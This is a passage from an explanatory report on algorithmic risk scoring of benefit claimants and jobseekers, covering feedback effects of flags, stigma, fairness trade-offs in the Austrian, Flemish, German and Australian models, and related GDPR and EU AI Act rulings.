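A caseworker who sees Denise's score of 62% may decide that helping her is pointless and stop telling her about vacancies. If Denise then stays on benefits, the score will look correct. Critics of risk scores often raise this danger, but there are no measurements of it from either ParentsNext or the Polish system. A caseworker could instead give Denise more time. Finding out how flags affect caseworkers' behaviour would require a trial in which they see some claimants' flags but not others'.

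The closest evidence from Poland is of counsellors' low expectations causing the flag, rather than resulting from it. Some counsellors thought homeless people belonged in the third profile and made sure they ended up there, whatever the automatic score.

### Shame, disrespect and public opinion

"Stigma" can mean the shame that claimants feel, the disrespect that officials show them, or the public's low opinion of people on benefits.

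ParentsNext provides evidence that a referral can cause shame. Parliament of Australia reports that many parents thought the agency had referred them because they had done something wrong. They received a letter and a text message, then a ten-minute call from an unknown number. The callers followed a script and couldn't answer questions beyond it. One woman who had left an abusive partner said the call left her crying on her bedroom floor, feeling that she had been given another abuser. The summons upset these parents because it came with a threat and hardly any explanation. A flag that Denise never hears about wouldn't shame her like this, but she also couldn't correct it if it were wrong.

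Officials' attitudes are easier to see in the Polish system. The training materials portrayed unemployed people as likely to cheat, and allowed counsellors to change a profile if someone's attitude didn't seem to match their answers. The scoring reflected a similar judgement, giving 8 points for registering to get a pre-retirement benefit and none for registering to get job offers. A scoring system can thus spread its designers' suspicions to every office in the country. But the Polish case isn't evidence that profiling made officials more suspicious, because the designers evidently distrusted claimants before the system existed.

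The public never sees Denise's flag, so the flag can't affect public opinion. A government that promotes a system for detecting "welfare dependency" might strengthen the belief that long-term recipients are to blame, but this is conjecture.

Shame can also keep people from claiming. In *An Economic Model of Welfare Stigma* (1983), the American economist Robert Moffitt tried to explain why many people don't take up welfare they are entitled to. He assumed that people weigh stigma against the money, and found that the stigma came mainly from being on welfare at all and didn't grow with the size of the payment. If that is right, stigma mostly deters people with small entitlements. Priya might give up her top-up to avoid the stigma, but Graham can't live without his pension.

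Ben Baumberg's British survey study, *The Stigma of Claiming Benefits* (2016), distinguished between people's own shame, their belief that others look down on claimants, and the experience of claiming. People reported these at quite different levels. In more recent American field experiments by Jessica Lasky-Fink and Elizabeth Linos, more people showed interest in rental assistance when the agency's messages used wording meant to reduce shame.

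These studies are about benefits in general, not risk flags, but they suggest that an agency should word its offers to flagged people carefully. They also suggest that a flagging system could deter some people from claiming if it became widely known and feared. An agency that measured only time on benefits would count those people as successes.

### How a flag can change later scores

Agencies build risk scores from their own records, and a flag can change those records. Suppose two claimants each miss one appointment in ten. If the agency flags one of them and calls her in 20 times a year, but sees the other only 5 times, the flagged claimant will on average miss two appointments a year and the other will miss one every two years. The flagged claimant's record will show four times as many missed appointments, even though the two are equally reliable.

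The effect on her next score depends on the model. The Polish questionnaire took account of missed meetings and refused job offers, so closer monitoring could push someone towards the third profile. Sansone and Zhu included sanctions in their Australian models partly as a possible sign of disorganisation, though they recognise that a sanction may also reflect other difficulties in a person's life. The fourth most important variable in their boosting model was whether the agency had stopped a benefit because the person failed an activity test, which checks that recipients are doing what they must to find work. Its influence was 3.8 out of 100, but that figure doesn't show whether it raised or lowered people's scores.

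In one LASSO model, claimants with more benefit suspensions had shorter predicted stays on welfare. An agency using the model might therefore sanction a flagged claimant several times, conclude that her risk of long-term dependence had fallen, and stop helping her.

Sanctions can also distort the outcomes a model learns from, because a cancelled payment looks like a short stay on benefits. A model trained on many such records will give low scores to similar people, who may need help.

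Withholding help can make a bad score worse. Someone who entered Poland's third profile with exactly 60 points soon after losing her job needed her score to drop by only one point to qualify for training. After two years out of work, her score was six points higher, so it had to drop by seven.

These effects follow from how the systems work, but nobody has measured their size. Sansone and Zhu's models have never guided real decisions, so the data can't contain the effects of the models' flags. The activity-test variable may also matter partly because it shows which benefit someone was on, since unemployed people face these tests and most disability pensioners don't.

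An agency could remove the simplest distortion by recording the share of appointments missed instead of the number. Both claimants in the example would then have a rate of 10%. The agency could also refit the model without sanction records and leave them out for good if accuracy hardly changed. Sanctions could still affect predictions, because stopping and restarting a payment may make someone's benefits look more erratic, and fluctuation in benefits was the most important variable in the LASSO model.

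### Making the offer voluntary

If Denise can refuse help without losing money, the flag can't lead to a sanction, and she has less reason to feel punished. But fewer people may take part. Parents who weren't required to join ParentsNext could volunteer, but in September 2022 only 832 of its 98,718 participants were volunteers. That figure probably understates demand, because many of the parents the programme was meant for already had to take part, and others may not have heard of it.

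The pandemic provided a better test, because the government suspended the obligations. Participation fell only from 86% to 75%, according to providers' association figures cited by the Parliament of Australia. But these parents already knew their providers, and a purely voluntary programme would have to attract people who didn't. In Austria's voluntary pilot, only 22% of eligible people joined.

The House committee wanted to keep some light obligations because it had heard that many of the most vulnerable parents would otherwise stay away. It was particularly concerned about parents who were isolated or had controlling partners. Mission Australia, a charity that ran ParentsNext services, suggested making only the first appointment compulsory, as another Australian programme already did, so that parents could find out what was on offer before deciding whether to continue. But the agency would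 still need some response to parents who missed that appointment, and suspending their payments would bring back the original problem.

### Flags that can only add help

An agency could promise that a flag will never take away a service that someone could otherwise use. Under this rule, Halina could have applied for training whatever her score, but she wouldn't have been guaranteed a place. If the budget is fixed, giving more places to flagged people leaves fewer for everyone else.

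The agency also has to decide what counts as help. The designers of ParentsNext saw its compulsory activities as support, while some parents compared the programme to coercive control. The simplest test is whether the person can refuse it, which would rule out compulsory courses but still let an agency excuse people from obligations, as Poland did for the third profile.

### Hiding the flag from staff who impose sanctions

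A caseworker who knows that Denise is "high risk" may be less willing to believe her reason for missing a meeting. The DWP already hides the risk rating from employees who check requests for advance payments, and an agency could also hide it from staff who decide on sanctions.

Hiding the flag would have changed little in ParentsNext, because everyone knew that the parents had met the selection rules, and suspensions were automatic. The House committee wanted government officials, rather than providers or computers, to make any decision affecting a parent's payment. That would at least let providers concentrate on helping. But even an official who couldn't see the flag would see more missed appointments for people who had been given more of them.

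Hiding the flag from sanctioning staff also doesn't prevent low expectations among the staff who provide help, because they need to know whom to help. The agency could give them an instruction such as "offer a longer first interview" instead of a score of 62%. Denise's caseworker would then know what to do without seeing a forecast of failure.

### Expiry dates

Denise's score describes her situation on the day she claims. If she works in her sister's café for two years and then has to claim again, the old flag should no longer affect how the agency treats her. An agency could delete each flag after a year unless a new score justified another. ParentsNext put a similar time limit on demerits, the marks that participants received for missing requirements. A parent risked a financial penalty only if she got more than five within six months.

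An expiry date on a flag limits how long a caseworker can hold an old prediction against someone, but it doesn't undo earlier harm, such as a missed course or a late fee. Any help that came with the flag should continue after it expires, or someone could lose her place halfway through a two-year course. The records behind the score also have to expire. If the agency deletes Denise's flag but keeps its records of the missed appointments that the flag led to, the model could flag her again the next day.

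## Are some groups wrongly flagged more often?

People can lose money, time or access to help because of a flag, so it matters whether a model makes more mistakes about some groups than others. A single accuracy figure isn't enough to judge this, because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. A model could be right about 80% of women and 80% of men, but its mistakes could leave women without help they need while giving men help they don't need.

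### Three ways to compare two groups

The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who would have left benefits anyway. The false negative rate is the share missed among people who become long-term recipients, or 100% minus recall. An agency can check whether each rate is the same in both groups. It can also check calibration, which here means that a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group.

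These three criteria conflict when the model is imperfect and long-term receipt is more common in one group than in the other, even though all three seem like minimum requirements. Suppose a model gives everyone a score of either 60% or 20%, and the agency flags everyone who scores 60%.

| | Renters | Homeowners |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 60% (flagged) | 500 | 250 |
| Score of 20% (not flagged) | 500 | 750 |
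| Become long-term recipients | 400 | 300 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated for both renters and homeowners. But among people who would have left benefits, renters are more than twice as likely as homeowners to be flagged. The model also misses half of the homeowners who stay on benefits, but only a quarter of the renters who do.

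The agency could give renters and homeowners the same error rates by ignoring the flags of one in four high-scoring renters, picked at random, and flagging one in eight low-scoring homeowners. The false positive rate would then be 25% in both groups and the false negative rate 44%. But flagged renters would have a 60% risk, compared with 49% for flagged homeowners. Two renters with identical records could also be treated differently, and the total number of mistakes would rise from 550 to 631.

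No cleverer adjustment can avoid this. The earlier formula for precision can be rearranged as

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = (recall ÷ false positive rate) × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate))

If both error rates are the same in the two groups, the first term on the right is also the same. The last term is 0.67 for renters and 0.43 for homeowners, so precision has to differ. Precision can be the same only if the base rates are equal or the model never flags anyone by mistake. In 2016 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with any number of levels.

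The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) reports that journalists found in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones, although race was not among its inputs. Its defenders replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both claims can be true, as the example of renters and homeowners shows. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* tentatively argues that when base rates differ, it is sometimes right to equalise the error rates even if this makes the scores less well calibrated.

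### Which mistake does the harm?

For a benefits agency, the answer depends on what happens to the people it flags. If the agency offers them voluntary help, the people harmed are those the model misses. Equalising the error rates in the example would then harm renters, because the agency would miss 175 renters who need help instead of 100.

If flagged people must take a course, those harmed are mainly the ones who would have left benefits anyway. Equalising the rate of wrongful flags between renters and homeowners would spare 50 renters a pointless course but send 75 more homeowners on one.

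If a flag takes help away, as Poland's third profile did, even a correct flag can do harm. Both error rates then leave out many of the people affected, so comparing the share of each group that is flagged is more useful. Researchers call it statistical parity when these shares are equal. In the example, half of the renters would lose access to help, but only a quarter of the homeowners would.

Ludo Struyven, who has studied the Flemish model, similarly argues in slides for Maynooth University's *Digitalisation in Public Employment and Guidance Services* that how much discrimination matters depends on whether the service supports jobseekers or monitors them.

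### Austria's three groups

Austria's employment service, the AMS, announced its model in October 2018. According to Bachberger-Strolz, in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, the idea went back to about 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the budget for helping people. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, used official documents to reconstruct how the model worked. The model made two predictions about each jobseeker and used them to sort people into three groups.

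| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High chances | More than a 66% chance of at least 90 days in unsubsidised work over the next 7 months | Fewer services, since these people should find work without them |
| Low chances | Less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days in unsubsidised work over the next 24 months | Supervision by an outside organisation, with less access to expensive programmes |
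| Middle | Everyone else | Most of the money for training and other programmes |

The system had 96 versions of the model, one for each combination of the two predictions, twelve points in a spell of unemployment and four kinds of jobseeker. The four kinds were people with a full four-year work record, people with a fragmented one, young adults, and people with a "migration background". The inputs were sex, age group, citizenship, education, health, care obligations, type of occupation, work history and the state of the local job market.

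The public argument began with *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), the contractor's description of the method, which included an example of the short-term formula. Being a woman had a weight of −0.14. Being over 30, having health problems and being a citizen of a country outside the EU also had negative weights. Care obligations had a negative weight only for women.

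A weight of −0.14 is small. The formula's reference group was young Austrian men with no more than compulsory schooling, who had an average chance of 54%. The deduction lowers that to about 50.5% for a woman with the same record, so she stays in the same group as the men. The weight matters near a threshold, where it can help or hurt her. A man with a 68% chance of finding work soon goes into the high-chance group and gets little support, while a woman with the same record has a 65% chance, so she goes into the middle group and gets more. But if the long-term formula had the same weight, a man with a 27% chance would stay in the middle group, while a woman with the same record would have a 24% chance and drop into the low one.

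The harm to women would have come from combining the model's negative weights with a rule that cut support for people with the lowest scores. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) notes that the same weights could in theory have brought disadvantaged jobseekers more support.

The AMS justified that rule by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for people with very good or very poor chances of finding work. This resembles the argument for ranking people by how much they would gain from help, but the model predicted only those chances.

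Allhutter and colleagues object that the system would have given less support to people employers already discriminate against. They contrast this with Australia, Ireland and Sweden, where employment services use similar predictions to give high-risk jobseekers extra support early. They also criticise the formula for adding up deductions, as if the obstacles facing a 51-year-old immigrant woman were the sum of those facing women, immigrants and people over 50.

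### The employment service's defence

In *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter answering questions from Austria's equal treatment ombud, AMS chairman Herbert Buchinger argued that the weights only described the job market as it was. The formula counted care obligations only for women because the data showed that these obligations affected women's chances of finding work but not men's. Some versions of the model raised women's scores, because women who had been unemployed for a long time were more likely to find work than comparable men.

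By his figures, the system would have placed a disproportionate number of women in the middle group, which got the most support. Women were under-represented in the low-chance group and even more so in the high-chance group. The outside organisations would offer people with low chances at least twice as much contact as the AMS's own offices did, but those people could choose to stay with the AMS.

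Buchinger also described safeguards against mistakes. The AMS had set the thresholds so that doubtful cases would fall into the middle group, and caseworkers would make the final decision. When the AMS compared caseworkers' judgements with the results of an early version of the model, the two matched in three cases out of four. Where they differed, the caseworkers tended to be slightly more pessimistic. The AMS therefore planned an extra check whenever a caseworker wanted to move someone down into the low-chance group.

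This answers the charge about women fairly well, but it is less convincing for other groups. The letter acknowledges that older people and refugees were over-represented in the low-chance group. It also concedes that a low score might exclude people from some programmes and so lead to indirect unequal treatment, but argues that special programmes and reserved budgets would keep that risk small. More frequent meetings with an adviser don't replace a training course for someone who needs a qualification.

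Johannes Kopf, another member of the AMS board, told critics that the service was committed to spending half of its resources on women (Kayser-Bril, 2019, *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*). This promised protection was already weakening. Buchinger wrote in the letter that the share would not necessarily stay at 50%, because the minister had changed the targets.

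The AMS did not publish the figures needed to compare mistakes between groups. It reported that at least 80 of every 100 people rated as having high chances found work as predicted, and that at least 85 of every 100 rated as having low chances did not. When the ombud asked about false positives and false negatives, the AMS replied that the distinction made no sense for this model.

A model can be equally precise for women and men and still make very unequal errors. Suppose the group predicted to have a high chance of finding work contains 100 women and 100 men, and 20 of each fail to find it. Precision is 80% for both sexes. But if 40 women and 200 men fail to find work in the whole system, then half of the women who needed support were denied it, compared with a tenth of the men.

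Because the system never launched nationally, nobody knows how these plans would have worked in practice.

### Young jobseekers in Vienna

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, were the first to test the Austrian model's errors on real people. They rebuilt the version for young adults from published weights and tested it on about 200 people, 30% of a sample of 678 jobseekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014. They used only the short-term prediction, because the AMS couldn't send people this young to outside organisations.

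The model performed poorly. Only half of the people it rated as having a high chance of finding work found it, compared with 73% in the official documentation. Its predictions were correct for 67% of the test group, but about two thirds of the group didn't find work, so rating nobody's chances as high would have been about as accurate.

The model's errors also differed by sex, though not in the direction the public debate had suggested. Young women were 9 percentage points more likely than young men to find work, but 19 points more likely to be rated as having a high chance of finding it. Among those who didn't find work, the model wrongly gave women this high rating 19 points more often than men. If a high rating meant less support, young women who needed help would have lost it far more often than young men who needed it.

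The weights help explain this. In the version for young adults, being a woman raised the score by 0.20 instead of lowering it. Care obligations lowered it by 1.05, again for women only. The model therefore moved young women without children closer to the high-chance group and young mothers much further from it.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Achterhold and colleagues' figures imply that the model gave high-chance ratings to about one in five women and fewer than one in fifty men, so the result is based on roughly 20 people in the test group. It is also unclear whether the mistakes would have led anyone to lose support. Buchinger wrote in the letter that the AMS would treat everyone under 25 as part of the middle group because the law guaranteed them training.

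Achterhold and colleagues then tried several ways of reducing the gap. In one, they adjusted the Austrian model's ratings after it had produced them, to bring men's and women's error rates closer together. In another, they fitted a new regression to the Viennese data while limiting the link between sex and the score.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of those rated high-chance who found work | Share of those without work wrongly rated high-chance | Gap in that error, women minus men |
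|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian model | 67% | 50% | 7% | 19 points |
| Austrian model, ratings adjusted | 64% | 38% | 11% | 4 points |
| New regression | 69% | 55% | 13% | 23 points |
| New regression with fairness rule | 66% | 49% | 13% | 0 points |

They consider the loss of accuracy tolerable. But adjusting the Austrian model narrowed the gap partly by raising the share of people wrongly left without support from 7% to 11%. Women gained less from this than the smaller gap suggests, and some men lost help they needed. The fairness rule did better, removing the gap without raising the overall rate of this error above the new regression's 13%, though it made the model worse at ranking people. The test included so few people that another sample could easily favour a different method.

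### Foreign-origin jobseekers in Flanders

The Flemish employment service left ethnic origin out of its model, but the model's errors still differed by origin. Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, examined these errors at the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. Among jobseekers who found work, the model had wrongly labelled those of foreign origin high-risk 2.6 times as often as those of Belgian origin.

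Leaving out origin doesn't remove its influence on the predictions, because the model uses related facts, such as how well someone speaks Dutch. Older people and people with disabilities were also wrongly flagged more often, according to Kern and colleagues' summary of the study.

Leaving a characteristic out of a model can harm the group that the omission is meant to protect. Suppose women with a certain record have a 60% chance of finding work and men with the same record have an 80% chance. A model that leaves out sex will give them all about 70%. Under Austria's rules, that model would put these women in the high-chance group and cut their support, while a model that included sex would keep them in the middle group.

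In Flanders, the size of the gap depended on the threshold below which a person's chance of finding work led the service to flag them. If the threshold is very low, the service flags only the people with the worst prospects, who disproportionately belong to disadvantaged groups. Raising it brings in more people from other groups, and the gap narrows. If the service flagged everybody, the gap would disappear, but the flags would be useless. Desiere and Struyven therefore built a graphical tool that shows policymakers how much accuracy they give up for a smaller gap.

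Simple rules don't avoid the problem. According to Junquera and Kern, a rule already in use in Flanders also raised more false alarms about foreigners than about Belgians. The rule was less unequal than the model when the model used its most accurate threshold. But the service could choose another threshold at which the model was exactly as unequal as the rule and still more accurate.

Effective help may explain part of the ratio of 2.6, because a correct warning counts as a false positive if a course then gets the person into work. Recent migrants who spoke little Dutch gained more than others from Flemish training, so this could inflate their measured error rate. The gap is probably too large for this to be the whole explanation.

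### Three selection rules in Germany

Kern and colleagues used German records to vary the selection rule while keeping the model the same. They gave priority to the tenth of jobseekers with the highest risk of long-term unemployment, the quarter with the highest risk, or the middle half, a rule similar to Austria's plan. They then compared women, non-Germans, non-German women and non-German men with everyone else.

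An invented example shows why the rule matters. One in five jobseekers here is not German.

| | Highest-risk quarter | Middle half | Lowest-risk quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Germans | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Germans | 20% | 53% | 27% |

Non-Germans are more than twice as likely as Germans to get a place if the agency helps the highest-risk quarter, but less likely if it helps the middle half, even though the scores are the same.

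Kern and colleagues used statistical parity and two other measures. Conditional statistical parity compares groups only among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as education. Consistency checks whether people with similar records get the same result. Kern and colleagues found that the rules had very different consequences for fairness. The study later appeared as *When small decisions have big impact* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2024). According to Achterhold and colleagues, it showed that models of similar accuracy differed greatly in fairness and tended to reinforce existing differences between German men and either women or non-Germans.

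Bach and colleagues found that equally accurate models flag different people. Together with the point above, this means the choice of model can shift help from one group to another without anyone deciding that it should.

### Fair predictions and the gender gap

All of these measures describe predictions or flags, but an agency may care more about whether women end up unemployed for longer than men. Zezulka and Genin (2024) studied this question using Swiss data. According to Achterhold and colleagues, the study showed that an algorithm can satisfy statistical parity and equality of opportunity (here, correctly identifying the same share of women as of men) without closing the gender gap in unemployment.

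To see why, suppose an agency has 1,000 women, 40% of whom would become long-term unemployed, and 1,000 men, 30% of whom would. The agency has 400 places on a course.

| How the agency shares out the places | Effect of the course on risk | Women long-term unemployed | Men long-term unemployed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No course | None | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| 200 women, 200 men | 10 points lower for everyone | 38% | 28% | 10 points |
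| 300 women, 100 men | 10 points lower for everyone | 37% | 29% | 8 points |
| 200 women, 200 men | 5 points lower for women, 10 for men | 39% | 28% | 11 points |

Giving the same share of women and men a place on a course leaves the gap between them unchanged, or widens it if the course works better for men. To narrow the gap, the agency has to give women more places or find a course that works better for them. Statistical parity would rule out giving women more places.

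Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. This claim is too strong for a system like Poland's, where the score largely determined what help someone could get. It fits better where caseworkers consider scores alongside other information.

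An agency can also build fairness into how it assigns people to programmes, instead of into the prediction. Achterhold and colleagues cite Körtner and Bach (2023), who showed that an algorithm can assign jobseekers to the programmes that work best while accounting for their unequal starting risks. This approach requires good estimates of who gains from each programme.

### Indigenous Australians

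In Sansone and Zhu's Australian data, Indigenous people make up 15.5% of one of the five groups of at-risk recipients that the clustering algorithm produced, but only 1.3% of the people whom the model predicted would receive no income support. Yet Indigenous status on its own accounts for only 1.3% of the variation in time on income support.

These figures are consistent, because a characteristic that few people share can't explain much of the variation across a whole population, even if it makes a large difference for those who have it. If 5% of the sample were Indigenous, for example, an R² of 1.3% would correspond to an average difference of about 11 months on income support over the four years between Indigenous and non-Indigenous people.

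Removing Indigenous status from the model would therefore have little effect on its overall accuracy, but it might also have little effect on who gets flagged. Benefit history, income and location could all carry some of the same information, as language skills did in Flanders.

Sansone and Zhu argue that a higher predicted risk could benefit Indigenous people if caseworkers use it to support them properly. They add that a consistent method could help expose or prevent caseworkers' biases. The first argument holds for housing assistance or counselling that people can refuse, but not for a compulsory programme like ParentsNext.

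The make-up of the at-risk groups also can't show whether the model is wrong about Indigenous people more often. They could be over-represented because more of them do stay on income support, because the model overestimates their risk, or both. An analyst could find out by comparing the error rates of Indigenous and other recipients among the 10,123 people whom Sansone and Zhu held out for testing. If 5% of those people were Indigenous, and 200 of these roughly 500 didn't stay on income support throughout, a false positive rate of 10% among the 200 would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a gap as large as the one in Flanders.

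## What does the law require of these systems?

Training a model, scoring a claimant, and checking whether the model makes more mistakes about one group than another all require people's personal records, and each use needs legal permission. In the European Union and Norway, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, such as a public task assigned to the agency by law. It requires a stronger basis for sensitive data such as health records.

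### Reusing old records to train a model

Past claimants gave the agency their details so that it could decide their claims. When the agency trains a model on those details, it uses them to help other people, perhaps years after the original claimants have left the benefit system.

Norway's labour and welfare agency, NAV, faced this problem with a model that predicts how long people will stay on sick leave. By week 26 of an absence, NAV must hold a meeting with the employee, the employer and whoever certified the illness, unless the meeting is obviously unnecessary. It has to decide in week 17 whether to hold the meeting, so its advisers must predict who will be back at work nine weeks later. NAV suspected it was calling too many meetings. It planned to show advisers a recommendation with three reasons to expect a longer absence and three to expect a shorter one.

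NAV took the almost finished model to the "sandbox" of Norway's data protection authority, where organisations can get advice on new technology. The project's final report, NAV (2022), treats using the model and training it as separate legal questions. NAV could probably use the model to support decisions, because the law already requires it to decide about meetings and lets it collect information for its tasks. The legal basis for training was more doubtful. Training would use far more data, much of it about people no longer on sick leave, including their diagnoses and free-text notes from their sick-leave certificates. The laws NAV relied on did not clearly allow it to use former claimants' records in this way. Without a legal basis for training the model, NAV couldn't use it either.

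The sandbox's conclusions are non-binding advice. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority's *NAV*, an English summary of the project, says that laws on personal information are seldom written in a way that allows machine learning, and it calls for explicit legislation. A later bill on housing benefit shows what such legislation could look like. According to Stortinget's *Innstilling fra kommunal- og forvaltningskomiteen om Endringar i bustøttelova*, the bill would give the housing benefit agency a clear legal basis for automated decisions. The proposal itself, Regjeringen's *Endringar i bustøttelova*, has a separate chapter on using personal data to test, run and develop the agency's computer systems.

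Checking a model for unfairness can raise the same problem. Researchers could compare the Flemish model's errors by ethnic origin only by using data that the model left out. According to NAV's report, using new data for such a check protects people from discrimination but reduces their privacy. In July 2026 the EU extended the legal basis for some processing to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A separate European Commission proposal from November 2025 would amend the GDPR, including its rules on developing AI. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), expected negotiations on the proposal to take at least two to three years.

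### Does scoring need its own statute?

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal decided that the main rules for profiling unemployed people had to be in an act of parliament. The 2014 law had left them to the labour minister, who set them out in a regulation. The ombudsman had challenged this, objecting that the law allowed personal data to be used without proper guarantees, according to RPO's *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*.

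In the Constitutional Tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the judges unanimously agreed with the ombudsman that, under the Polish constitution, only a statute can oblige people to disclose information about themselves, and a statute must set out how the authorities collect it. A minister's regulation can fill in details only within a specific authorisation from parliament. The tribunal allowed the profiling provision to remain in force for up to twelve months. The judges hadn't banned profiling, so parliament could have used that time to write the questions and scoring rules into a statute, but Poland abolished the system in 2019.

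Austria's data protection authority made a similar argument when it banned the employment service's model in August 2020. It said turning ordinary facts about a jobseeker into a forecast creates "informational added value", which the law must expressly allow. The country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, disagreed in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). It held that under the GDPR a statute doesn't have to mention the scoring, as long as the statute describes the agency's task clearly enough and the scoring serves that task.

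The Austrian statute describes the task in detail and lists the data that the employment service may use. The list, as published on the legal website JUSLINE, includes a jobseeker's skills, income, partner's income and any care duties that limit when they can work. The court thought jobseekers could foresee that the service would use such data to judge their chances of finding work. It also accepted the use of health data, because getting people into work is a substantial public interest and the model used data only on health problems that restricted the work someone could do.

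The Polish judges tested profiling against their constitution, while the Austrian judges tested it against the GDPR after deciding that a stricter rule in Austria's data protection law didn't apply. An agency can therefore satisfy the GDPR and still break its country's constitution. The Austrian ruling also concerned assessing current jobseekers, so it doesn't settle NAV's question about training a model on the records of people who have left.

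### When is a score an automated decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law permits them and provides safeguards. A benefits agency will usually need the last exception.

Agencies used to be able to argue simply that a caseworker makes the decision and the model only informs it. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. SCHUFA didn't decide who got a loan, but the bank almost always refused people with low scores. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank's action depended heavily on it. Otherwise people would have had little protection,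 because SCHUFA could have said that the bank made the decision, and the bank couldn't have explained how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The ruling came while the Austrian dispute was still in the courts. The data protection authority had banned the model from 1 January 2021 unless the employment service had a suitable legal basis by then. Advisers would have had to start using the model that day. The authority feared that they would simply accept the result, and argued that internal guidelines telling them to think for themselves were not binding. A lower court, the Federal Administrative Court, lifted the ban in December 2020 because advisers made the final decision.

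Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that decision. It held that a decision could count as automated even if an adviser had the final say, provided the score decisively guided which of the three groups a jobseeker went into. The lower court had to find out how much the score mattered in practice. The system's legality could depend on that finding, because the judges could see nothing in the employment service's statute that permitted automated decisions.

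On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again sided with the employment service. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the court's reasons. Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker first. They had training in what the model left out, such as debt, housing and motivation, and they could correct its result without the software changing it back. Each office could also see how often advisers corrected results and step in if advisers routinely accepted the model's results. People in the low group could still use 90% to 95% of support measures, though not expensive specialist training.

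The court didn't allow an ordinary appeal, but the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The employment service won the case, but it had already deleted everything connected with the model in 2020, losing most of the roughly 2.5 million euros it had invested. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the model, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

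The 2025 ruling is better evidence of how to design a lawful system than of how advisers behave. Advisers had used the model only in a voluntary pilot, so nobody knows what they would have done once they had to use it and were short of time. A system in actual use would allow a better test of whether advisers judge independently. Austrian advisers had disagreed with an early version of the model in about one case in four, so if they kept judging independently, they would change the result for about 250 of every 1,000 jobseekers. In Poland, where counsellors saw the computer's result first, they changed about 6 in 1,000. An agency could run this check regularly by having caseworkers write down their own view of some claimants before they see the score.

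### Effects serious enough to count

A decision based entirely on a score falls under Article 22 only if it significantly affects the person. NAV considered this because it hoped eventually to call people to meetings automatically. Anyone summoned has to attend and, in the worst case, can lose sick pay for staying away, so the report concluded that an automatic summons could be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. A decision not to hold a meeting probably wouldn't be, as long as the person had a real chance to ask for one, though the report added that not everyone on sick leave has the energy to ask.

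By the same reasoning, an automatic offer of a course that Denise can refuse is probably lawful without special legislation, while an automatic order to attend may not be. Shutting her out of training, as happened to people given the third profile in Poland, could also count, because it denies her something she can't get by asking.

Since the SCHUFA judgment, the prediction itself can count as a decision if advisers nearly always follow it. NAV's report assumed that only the summons could be a decision, so that part of its reasoning is now out of date.

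### Is an early-warning model "high-risk" AI?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that put a system in this class. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

A model that decides who can get a benefit is clearly on the list, but one that only directs support is harder to place. If a caseworker uses scores like Denise's to decide whom to phone first, the model doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility, and the agency has a good argument that the entry doesn't apply. When people with certain scores can't get counselling or subsidised jobs, the model does determine eligibility, and the entry applies if those are essential services. The act's preamble mentions social services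 that protect people who lose their jobs, which suggests that at least some of them are. Another entry covers systems that determine access to vocational training institutions or assign people to them, so a model that allocates places on courses could be high-risk under that one.

Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's work or economic situation, as every early-warning model does. But the profiling rule applies only to listed systems, so a model isn't high-risk merely because it profiles people. The agency that phones people in order of risk can still argue that its model isn't on the list, but if it loses that argument, it can't use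 the exemption.

The act might not cover Poland's questionnaire at all. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and civil servants had set the questionnaire's points by judgement. This would be an odd result, since the questionnaire affected people's access to help more than many machine-learning models do.

The act requires the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. The original deadline was February 2026. The examples could help an agency with a borderline case, but only the courts can give a binding interpretation of the act.

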